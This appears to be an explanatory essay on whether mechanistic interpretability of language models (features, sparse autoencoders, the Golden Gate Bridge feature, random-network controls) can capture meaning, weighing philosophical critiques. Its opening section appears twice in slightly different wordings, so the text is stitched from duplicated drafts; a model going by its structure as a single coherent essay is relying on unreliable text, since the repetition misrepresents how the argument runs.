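# Whether mechanistic explanations of neural networks can capture what a model means

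## What a mechanistic explanation is, and what "meaning" can refer to

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained neural network's behaviour by the causal processes inside it. Much of it concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers look for the parts of a model that matter to a particular behaviour, then alter those parts to test whether they do. Because language models mostly produce text, researchers tend to describe their findings in terms of meaning, saying for example that one pattern of numbers stands for a bridge and another for sadness. Philosophers, literary theorists and social scientists have objected that meaning can't be found inside a network. They argue that communities of people make meaning out of shared habits, feelings and dealings with the world, none of which a network contains.

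Whether they are right depends on what counts as a mechanistic explanation and even more on what "meaning" refers to, since the word has at least five senses.

### From text to numbers and back

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into short strings of characters, or tokens, and gives each one an identifying number. Tokens need not be words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes a common method that builds the tokeniser's vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together. A tokeniser that learned from English will probably have an entry for "ee" and none for "aa".

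Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, called a vector. The network transforms these vectors through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The activations depend on the text and on another set of numbers, the parameters, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. There can be trillions of them. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San", for example, a competent model will put most of the probability on "Francisco". Software then picks one token, with a degree of randomness that an engineer sets, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next token.

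Training, rather than a person, sets a language model's parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how the parameters start at random values, the model predicts the next word of a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. After trillions of rounds, researchers can read every parameter but still can't explain why the model answers as it does.

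Researchers look for features rather than studying single units of the network, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that they treat as one element of what the network represents. A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A person or another model then looks at the texts that strongly activate a feature and gives it a feature label, a description of what it stands for.

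A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of induction heads. A model given the string "ABABA" can predict "B" using attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another. Some heads locate an earlier "A", others pick up the token that came after it, and the model repeats that token. This is a real discovery about how models work, but it doesn't explain how the model detects that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern, or how the information from the heads is turned into the output.

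To test whether a circuit or feature does what they claim, researchers intervene, which means that they change an activation on purpose and see how the output changes. In steering, they push the activations towards or away from a feature. In patching, they record activations on one prompt and insert them while the model processes another. Finding information in the activations is much weaker evidence, as Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. If someone threw block letters that spell a word into a pond, an observer with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word, let alone understands it. Similarly, a probe, which is a classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations, can succeed without showing that the network represents that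 property.

Interventions also have problems. Quanta Magazine reports that when researchers switched off part of a model, other parts sometimes took over its function. It also reports that researchers could sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by changing a part of the model other than the one where strong evidence had located that knowledge.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

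Philosophers of science had a notion of mechanistic explanation before language models existed. According to Millière and Buckner, such an explanation identifies the parts of a system, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation by which they produce the phenomenon, as when we explain a clock by its gears. Here, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable in the system stays fixed.

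This definition excludes remarks that a language model is "just matrix multiplication" or "just next-token prediction", because they only redescribe the model. Millière and Buckner call this the Re-description Fallacy. Such a description may be true, but it doesn't explain why a particular prompt led to a particular answer.

For neural networks in particular, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, lay down four conditions. A mechanistic explanation has to be:

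- model-level, so that it concerns the neural network alone and leaves out the surrounding software that samples tokens, writes prompts or calls tools;
- ontic, so that the things it mentions really exist in the model;
- causal-mechanistic, so that it runs step by step from cause to effect without gaps;
- falsifiable, so that it yields predictions which a test could prove wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the two middle conditions with everyday examples. In one, a pen falls from a desk, and the explanation given is that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. They count this as causal-mechanistic, because one thing leads to the next, but not as ontic, because there is no aether. In the other, a metal rod gets longer in the heat. "All metals expand when heated" is a true law that covers the case, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. The mechanism is that the atoms vibrate harder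 and so sit further apart on average.

Passing the four tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the right one. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), describes a case in which two groups studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and reached two seemingly valid explanations whose mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

In practice, people use "mechanistic" far more loosely than this. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the word in interpretability research. The narrow technical use requires a claim about causal mechanisms, while the broad technical use covers any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural use covers any work from one community, which grew up among researchers concerned with AI safety, whatever the work's method. The broad cultural use covers all interpretability research. Chris Olah, who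 later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight which pixels matter to an image classifier. The dispute over meaning is about the narrow technical use, because the critics object to explaining language by inner causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is a strict version of that use.

### Five questions about one sentence

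Suppose a model outputs "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco", and someone asks what that means. They could be asking any of these things:

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| What does the speaker intend? | What the speaker wants an audience to take from the sentence |
| What do the words mean in English? | The conventions that English speakers keep to |
| What do the words refer to? | Which bridge and which city the words pick out |
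| What do the internal states represent? | What the activations carry information about, and what the network does with it |
| What does the sentence signify to a reader? | The reader's knowledge, memories and feelings |

The answers all agree for a sentence this ordinary, which is probably why people conflate them, but they differ in other cases.

Paul Grice is the philosopher usually cited for the distinction between what a speaker means and what the words mean. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time. The words mean that the colleague is punctual, but the speaker wants to convey that there is nothing else good to report. Language models often draw this inference correctly, though the field "remains deeply divided" on whether they understand anything by doing so. Inferring a speaker's intention is also different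 from having an intention of one's own.

What a speaker intends to say can also differ from what the audience understands. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that there is a bat in the window. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they take her to be talking about one, and on that reading her sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. They offer no survey, and I suspect some readers will hesitate to agree.

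## What a mechanistic explanation is, and what "meaning" can refer to

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by the causal processes inside it. Much of it concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers look for the internal parts of a model that matter to a particular behaviour, then alter those parts to test whether they do. Because the behaviour is mostly writing, researchers tend to describe their findings in terms of meaning, saying, for example, that one pattern of numbers stands for a bridge and another for sadness. Philosophers, literary theorists and social scientists have objected that meaning cannot be found inside a network. They argue that communities of people make meaning out of shared habits, feelings and dealings with the world, none of which exist inside a network.

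Whether they are right depends on what counts as a mechanistic explanation and, even more, on what "meaning" refers to, since the word has at least five senses.

### From text to numbers and back

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first converts text into them. It cuts the text into short strings of characters, called tokens, which need not be words, and gives each one an identifying number. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe a common method that builds the vocabulary of tokens by merging characters that often occur together. A tokeniser trained on English will probably have a token for "ee" but not for "aa".

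Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, called a vector. The network transforms the vectors through a long series of arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The activations depend on both the text and the network's parameters, which are numbers that stay the same from one prompt to the next. A network can have trillions of parameters. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San", any competent model will put most of the probability on "Francisco". Software then picks one token, with a degree of randomness that an engineer sets, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next token.

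Nobody chooses the parameters by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training sets them. The parameters start at random values, the model predicts the next word of a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. After trillions of rounds, researchers can read every number in the model but still can't say why it answers as it does.

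A single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that they treat as one element of what the network represents. A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A person or another model then reads the texts that strongly activate a feature and gives it a feature label, a description of what the feature stands for.

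A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses the example of induction heads. Given the string "ABABA", a model can predict "B" using attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another. Some heads locate an earlier "A", others pick up the token that came after it, and the model repeats that token. This is a real discovery about how models work, but it doesn't explain how the model detects that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern, or how it produces the output after the heads have acted.

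Researchers test whether a circuit or feature does what they claim by intervening, which means changing an activation on purpose and seeing how the output changes. In steering, they push the activations towards or away from a feature. In patching, they record activations on one prompt and insert them while the model processes another. Finding information in the activations proves much less, as Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate with an analogy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. If someone threw block letters that spell a word into a pond, an observer with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word, let alone understands it. Similarly, a probe, which is a classifier trained to read some property off a network's activations, can succeed without showing that the network represents that property.

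Interventions also have problems. Quanta Magazine reports that when researchers switched off part of a model, other parts sometimes took over its function. It also reports that researchers could sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by changing a different part from the one where strong evidence had located that knowledge.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

The notion of mechanistic explanation comes from philosophy of science and predates language models. According to Millière and Buckner, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation by which they produce the phenomenon, as one might explain a clock by its gears. Here, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable in the system stays fixed.

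Under this definition, calling a language model "just matrix multiplication" or "just next-token prediction" doesn't explain it. It only describes the model again in other words, which Millière and Buckner call the Re-description Fallacy. The description may be true, but it doesn't explain why a particular prompt led to a particular answer.

For neural networks in particular, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, lay down four conditions. A mechanistic explanation has to be:

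- model-level, so that it concerns the neural network alone and leaves out the surrounding software that samples tokens, writes prompts or calls tools;
- ontic, so that the things it mentions really exist in the model;
- causal-mechanistic, so that it runs step by step from cause to effect without gaps;
- falsifiable, so that it yields predictions which a test could prove wrong.

Everyday examples clarify the two middle conditions. Suppose someone explains a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count this as causal-mechanistic, because each step leads to the next, but not as ontic, because there is no aether. "All metals expand when heated" is a true law that covers a metal rod getting longer in the heat, but it leaves out the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate harder and so sit further apart on average.

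Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the right one. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite a case in which two groups studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced two explanations that both seemed valid but described inconsistent mechanisms.

In practice people use the word "mechanistic" far more loosely than this, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of it in interpretability research. The narrow technical use requires a claim about causal mechanisms, while the broad technical use includes any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural use covers any work from one community, which grew up among AI safety researchers, whatever the work's method. The broad cultural use covers all interpretability research. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, coined the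 term "mechanistic interpretability" to set the study of circuits apart from methods that highlight which pixels of an image matter to a classifier. The dispute over meaning is about the narrow technical use, because the critics object to explaining language by inner causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is a strict version of that use.

### Five questions about one sentence

Suppose a model outputs "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco", and someone asks what that means. They could be asking any of these things:

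| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| What does the speaker intend? | What the speaker wants an audience to take from the sentence |
| What do the words mean in English? | The conventions that English speakers keep to |
| What do the words refer to? | Which bridge and which city the words pick out |
| What do the internal states represent? | What the activations carry information about, and what the network does with it |
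| What does the sentence signify to a reader? | The reader's knowledge, memories and feelings |

The answers all agree for a sentence this ordinary, which is probably why people don't distinguish them, but they differ in other cases.

The philosopher Paul Grice is the usual authority for the distinction between what a speaker means and what the words mean. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time. The words mean that the colleague is punctual, but the speaker means that there is nothing else good to report. Language models can draw this inference correctly, but inferring someone else's intention is different from having one, and the field "remains deeply divided" on whether drawing such inferences amounts to understanding anything.

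A speaker's intention can also differ from what the audience understands. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to be talking about the sports equipment, and on that reading her sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. They offer no survey, and some readers may be unsure. But a speaker can't mean just anything by a word. Sita can't use "boot" in its British sense of a car's storage space among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to recognise what she intends.

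Reference is a separate matter again. Take another of their examples: "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Everybody who speaks English knows what "she" and "her" mean, and the conventions of English still leave open who was wearing whose glasses. Proper names such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" hide this gap. (The bridge's northern end is in Marin County, as it happens. That bears on whether the model's sentence is strictly true and makes no difference to which bridge it is about.)

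Two models could output the bridge sentence for different reasons. One might have been trained on the string so often that it produces the ending automatically. The other might pass through an internal state that it also uses to answer questions about what the bridge spans. The sentence's English meaning is the same, but the representational content, what the internal state is about, presumably differs. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an activation pattern a representation of a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses this information, and the pattern could misrepresent, so that patching it in would make the model treat an input without the property as if it had it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic's researchers reported in Claude is the best-known candidate for such a representation.

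Even so, Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that it is not entirely clear whether activations are about the world. They borrow an old argument for believing in electrons: it would be a miracle for a theory to predict so well if the things it describes didn't exist. Networks also predict extraordinarily well, so their inner structure probably corresponds to something real. This seems reasonable, but language models predict text, and the argument alone doesn't show whether their structure corresponds to bridges, for example, or to the ways people write about them.

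Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and doubt that the internals could even distinguish the two kinds of bat, arguing that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind the text is about. This is true of the vector with which a token enters the network, but not of the activations in later layers. There, attention heads have mixed in information from earlier words, so "bat" produces different activations after "cave" than after "pitcher". Researchers can study this difference, though whether it amounts to a difference in meaning is open to question.

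Meaning can also refer to what a sentence evokes in its reader. A former San Franciscan may feel homesick at the sentence, and an engineer may think of cables. Some researchers think all the meaning of a model's output comes from the reader. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites Cowley's view that such outputs persuade through familiarity and that people add the meaning in their own activity with language. One can hold this view and deny models meaning in every other sense, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to doing both. They argue that words have literal meaning only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that model outputs are meaningless because models have no such intentions. They grant that these outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

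### Three things "capture" can express

Someone who says that a mechanistic explanation captures what a model means is making one of three claims. The constitutive claim is that the model's meaning something consists in facts inside the network. The evidential claim is weaker, that these facts help an observer tell what the model means. The causal claim is that they explain why the model produces and uses words as it does.

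A ten-pound note is worth ten pounds because people and institutions accept it, not because of anything in the press that printed it. A full account of the press explains why the ink lies where it does, and it may help a bank clerk spot a forgery, but it doesn't explain the note's value. The critics think that meaning is like that value. If they are right, the causal and evidential claims can be true while the constitutive claim is false.

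A steering experiment supports a causal claim, while a probe supports at most an evidential one, for the reason the pond illustrates. No experiment supports the constitutive claim without some philosophy, and at least some people who rate the internal findings highly accept this. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the findings make it increasingly hard to portray language models as mere imitators of linguistic patterns, but only once the findings are fitted into a theory of what understanding is.

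### The critics' general argument

Stripped of detail, the case against mechanistic explanations of meaning goes like this:

1. What a model means depends on facts outside the network.
2. Mechanistic explanations cite only facts inside the network.
3. So mechanistic explanations cannot capture what a model means.

The best-known support for the first premise comes from the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge. According to *Technohybridism*, they hold that what an expression means depends partly on a community's practices, because speakers divide the labour of knowing what words apply to and defer to common usage. On this view, many of the facts that matter to meaning are social. This is a form of externalism, the view that meaning or content depends partly on facts outside the speaker or system. *Reify This* (2026), by Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht in The Ideas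 Letter, makes a related point. It objects that interpretability researchers look for a causal mechanism "under the hood", whereas language is something people maintain together by questioning one another's intent and interpretations.

The strength of the premise depends on which of the five questions is being asked. It is hard to deny for what words mean in English and for what a sentence signifies to a reader. Most philosophers also accept it for reference, though the details are disputed. It applies to representational content too, on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, even though this sense of meaning seems the most internal to the network. They explain representation as a correspondence with features of the input, and hence of the external world, so it depends partly on something outside the network. Anyone who rejects the premise altogether has to hold that content consists purely in how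 internal states relate to one another, a position that some defend.

The premise that mechanistic explanations stay inside the network follows from the model-level condition, but it is much less secure as a claim about mechanisms in general. Millière and Buckner's definition doesn't require all the parts of a mechanism to be inside one network, so it also covers wide mechanisms, whose parts include things such as training data, users or other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the field's focus on the model alone a "historically contingent fact". A critic who uses this premise is therefore relying on a well-established custom.

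Suppose both premises are true. The conclusion then counts directly against the constitutive claim, because an account that cites only inner facts must leave out part of what meaning consists in. The evidential claim is unaffected, because activations could be evidence of communal usage, just as the rings inside a tree are good evidence of droughts outside it. The causal claim is also unaffected, at least when the question is why a given prompt led to a given output, since the parameters and the prompt together determine the output probabilities. But explaining why the parameters have those values requires describing the training and the large amount of human writing used in it.

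Critics who want to refute the evidential claim as well need a further premise, and *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (2026) supplies one. It argues that patching, circuit tracing and the methods behind sparse autoencoders all assume that internal states have the same meaning in every context. Its experiments measured how interpretations vary together across contexts, and it concludes that no assignment of fixed meanings to internal states could reproduce the correlations. If that conclusion holds beyond the processing it measured, it is a serious problem for anyone who gives a feature one label and relies on that label everywhere. It is less of a problem for patching, which shows what changing an activation does on a particular prompt. That result holds even if the same activation would mean something different on another prompt.

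## Internal features and the labels researchers give them

A feature that researchers find in a language model is a direction in a space of numbers, and someone then has to describe in words what it stands for. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). People still argue about the experiment, and its procedure is common.

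### How the bridge feature got its label

The team ran text through the model and recorded its activations at one point, halfway through the layers, where they expected to find abstract features. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the recordings. If x is one recorded list of activations, the autoencoder has to build a copy of it, x̂, out of a fixed stock of F directions:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

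Each d is a direction, and each f(x) is a number, never below zero, that gives the strength of that feature on this input. The constant b is the same for every input. Training adjusts the directions, the constant and the rule that computes the strengths, so as to minimise on average

‖x − x̂‖² + λ[f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖]

The first term is the error in the copy. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. The researchers set λ, the weight of this penalty, to 5 and admitted they had little confidence that the resulting measure was the best one. Neither term refers to bridges or to any other concept.

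"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

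To find out what a feature responds to, the researchers collected the 20 texts in their dataset that activated it most. For feature 31,164,353 of the largest autoencoder, all 20 mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, including one from a traveller who wanted to see it before sunset, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" was easy to choose. The researchers then had Claude 3 Opus grade how well roughly 1,000 texts that activated the feature matched the label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match, and checked some of the grades by hand. The texts that activated the feature strongly fitted the label very well. Texts about other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments also activated it, but more weakly.

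This feature was one of four that the team picked because they were straightforward to interpret, so it is weak evidence about the millions of others. The team also tested 100 random features and 100 random neurons (single units of the network). Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each and used it to predict activations on new texts. By this test, the features were significantly more interpretable on average than the neurons.

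Finally, Templeton and colleagues intervened on the model by clamping the bridge feature, which means holding it at a fixed value while the model ran. They set it to ten times the highest value they had observed. According to Anthropic's announcement, the model normally answers "what is your physical form?" by saying that it has none, but with the feature clamped, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also put a version of the altered model online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

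### What would make the label true

A label is true in a modest sense if it correctly predicts which texts activate the feature. But "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" sounds like a stronger claim, that the feature represents the bridge. Harding's three criteria for representation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, are a reasonable test of that claim. The feature must carry information about the bridge, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the feature to misrepresent.

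The bridge feature is a good source of information about the bridge, in a sense long used in philosophy. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. When the feature is strongly active, the bridge is almost certainly a topic of the text. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the feature becomes active whenever the bridge comes up. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and in each language this feature had the highest average activation. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

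The experiment is weaker evidence of use than its fame suggests. The researchers turned the feature up on prompts unrelated to the bridge, which shows that later layers respond to the direction. But Harding's criterion is whether the model relies on the information in its ordinary work. A better test would be to turn the feature down while the model answers questions about the bridge and see whether the answers get worse.

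The same paper has a feature for errors in computer code that comes closer to passing this test. Given a short Python program with a variable misspelled as "rihgt", the model normally predicts an error message. When the researchers clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that the program would have produced without the typo. (Even this isn't quite ordinary work, since the strength of a feature never falls below zero by itself.)

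Misrepresentation is harder to assess for the bridge feature than for a feature for addition, where the test has a right answer. The addition feature activates on functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues artificially activated this feature while the model read a function that multiplies, and asked for the output given 1 and 2. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum, which is the error one would expect from the feature's label.

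"I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is also false, but it is much less clear what the feature misrepresented. If the feature represented the fact that the input mentions the bridge, the model would be expected to respond as if the user had brought it up. Instead, the model's output identified the model as the bridge. The feature's role in the later layers may be closer to "talk about the bridge", which can't be true or false.

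Weak activations raise a similar problem, because researchers can't count a feature's errors until they decide what it is supposed to represent. A faint response to another San Francisco landmark could be a small mistake about the bridge or a correct response to something broader. Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons for such activations. For example, the model might use activation strength to represent confidence, the autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly inaccurate.

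Some philosophers would drop the third criterion, misrepresentation. Harding wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues in reply that neither explains anything on its own, so a list of criteria for detecting representations can leave misrepresentation out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for its own purposes. Dropping it may be right if the aim is only to detect representations. It is harder to drop in a dispute about meaning, because the possibility of being wrong is a large part of what distinguishes a state that is about something from one that merely varies with it.

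### The comparison with intelligence testing

The sharpest attack on feature labels is in "Reify This", the essay by Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht in The Ideas Letter. To reify something is to treat an abstraction as if it were a thing. Their model for the mistake is the history of IQ, as the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould told it in *The Mismeasure of Man*, and the argument goes roughly like this:

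1. Factor analysis takes many correlated measurements and summarises them by a smaller number of components.
2. It will find components in any data whatsoever, so a component is not evidence of a real thing.
3. Psychometricians such as Charles Spearman nevertheless took one component of test scores, called g, to be intelligence itself, and then used it to explain the scores.
4. A sparse autoencoder is a modern form of factor analysis.
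5. So its features are not concepts just because it found them, and researchers who label them as concepts repeat Spearman's mistake.

For the second premise they suggest collecting data on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews, which would also yield a component. They add a complaint about who does the labelling. The psychometricians at least had to stop and interpret their components, whereas Anthropic passed this step to a language model, and the authors call the result automated reification. (They go on to make a related charge against the chains of association in chatbot conversations.)

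The fourth premise's comparison between sparse autoencoders and factor analysis is partly fair. Both methods describe data as a weighted sum of learned components, and both can be run just as easily on meaningless data. But factor analysis is supposed to reduce many variables to a few, while a sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list that is nearly all zeros. According to the theory of g, one quantity lies behind every kind of mental performance. The bridge feature, by contrast, is inactive on almost everything and strongly active on one topic. A prediction of such a specific pattern is much more likely to fail, so finding the pattern is more impressive.

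Still, this doesn't justify inferring that a model has a concept because the autoencoder found it. Interpretability researchers Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Position*. They argue that a sparse autoencoder supplies directions that reconstruct the activations efficiently, which doesn't prove that the directions correspond to a unique set of concepts.

The essay's account of the experiment is unreliable in its details, though this doesn't affect the argument much. It gives the famous prompt as "What are you?", but the question in Anthropic's announcement is about physical form. It mentions a translation into Tagalog, which is not among the languages in the original paper's examples. It says that the researchers forced the relevant numbers "not to change", but not that they held them at ten times the maximum, which would have helped the authors' case.

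Templeton and colleagues present the interpretation of the bridge feature as their own and use a model to grade it. Claude wrote the explanations in other parts of the study, such as the comparison with neurons. The absurd labels that the essay quotes, such as "numeric values and related words" for a phrase about Homer and an epic journey, come from later experiments by other researchers, whom it doesn't name. The essay also claims that there are hundreds or thousands of senseless texts for every clean example, but it gives no count. The charge that the bridge is a cherry-picked example is better supported, since the original paper says that the four features are not representative.

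Using a model to label features isn't obviously worse than having people do it, since human labels, such as Spearman's for g, are also open to question. An automated label can be tested on new texts, as in the comparison with neurons. The label "numeric values" should fail this test if the feature activates on Homer. But passing the test doesn't necessarily show what researchers hoped it would.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

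If a sparse autoencoder will find components in anything, it should find them in a network that has never learned a thing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with language models from the Pythia family, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

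- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with random numbers in place of all its parameters, drawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones;
- the same, except that it kept the trained vectors for the tokens;
- the model as it was before its first step of training;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for each token every time the token occurred.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether tokens in a set of texts had been marked correctly. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding that the method could distinguish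 trained from random single-layer networks.

This weakens the case for citing a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has recovered what a model learned. It also confirms much of what Weatherby and his co-authors suspected, though they don't cite it.

The labels for the random networks may still be accurate. A random network gives the word "way" the same vector every time, and later layers scramble that vector consistently, so a feature can reliably track the word. "The word 'way'" is then a good label, but it describes a property of the text that the network preserves rather than a concept the network learned. The control failed because it destroyed this consistency.

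Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differ in how many distinct tokens activate each feature. Features of the random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if features there are more abstract. By this standard the bridge feature looks like a product of learning, because it responds to photographs and to the bridge's name in several scripts, which a feature that tracks one token can't do. The random-network result therefore undermines the average score much more than it undermines this particular feature.

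*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the worry to other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, reported regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for a randomised version of BERT, an older language model. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, the network produced activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

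The usual statistical correction removes the correlations. For the harder cases, the recommended remedy is to repeat every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and report only effects larger than those found in the copy. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

### Whether another autoencoder would find the same features

If features existed in the model whether or not anyone looked for them, a second search should find the same ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists results that vary with the random starting point among the common failures of interpretability methods in general. It also cites exhaustive studies of toy models in which many incompatible explanations fitted the same behaviour.

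The features in Templeton and colleagues' results depend on the size of the autoencoder. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, which split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each more specific than the original. The two larger autoencoders also had a group of features about earthquakes with no counterpart near the San Francisco feature in the smallest. Whether Claude 3 Sonnet is said to have one concept of San Francisco or eleven therefore depends on the autoencoder size the researchers chose.

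This problem is less serious than it sounds, because the new directions lie close to the old one. Coarse and fine sets of features can both be accurate, just as a map that shows a city as a dot and a map that shows its streets can both be accurate. But the number of features, like the number of marks on a map, probably reflects the level of detail rather than a fact about the model.

The model could list all of London's boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that many more features remain to be found. They also saw that an autoencoder tends to have a feature for a concept only if the concept is common enough in the data. They estimated that an autoencoder would need on the order of a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

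### The strong feature hypothesis

The hope for ever larger dictionaries rests on the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that everything a model represents corresponds to a direction in its activations and that each of these directions has a single, understandable meaning. If this is true, a complete enough catalogue of features would describe the model's whole computation. The weak version is only that models represent some things as directions, and plenty of evidence supports it. Even some researchers who build sparse autoencoders criticize the strong version.

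One objection is that a larger dictionary of features can be a worse description of a model. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six features describe this fully. An autoencoder with capacity for more may instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape, which would not show that the model combines colour and shape. With unlimited capacity, it could learn a separate feature for every text in its training data, which would explain nothing.

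Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together single out New York City. The model may represent the missing London boroughs in a similar way, by combining other features, so perhaps even a larger dictionary would not contain borough features.

Labelling by example also misses anything that has no counterpart in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which has a clear job, but a person who saw only the program's inputs and outputs would struggle to name it. A network may well have similar internal variables. Labels can also be wrong when a feature's examples are easy to read. In small models, some features are part of a circuit that tracks whether a noun is singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but a label based on the texts that activate them most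 would be too narrow to describe what they do in that circuit.

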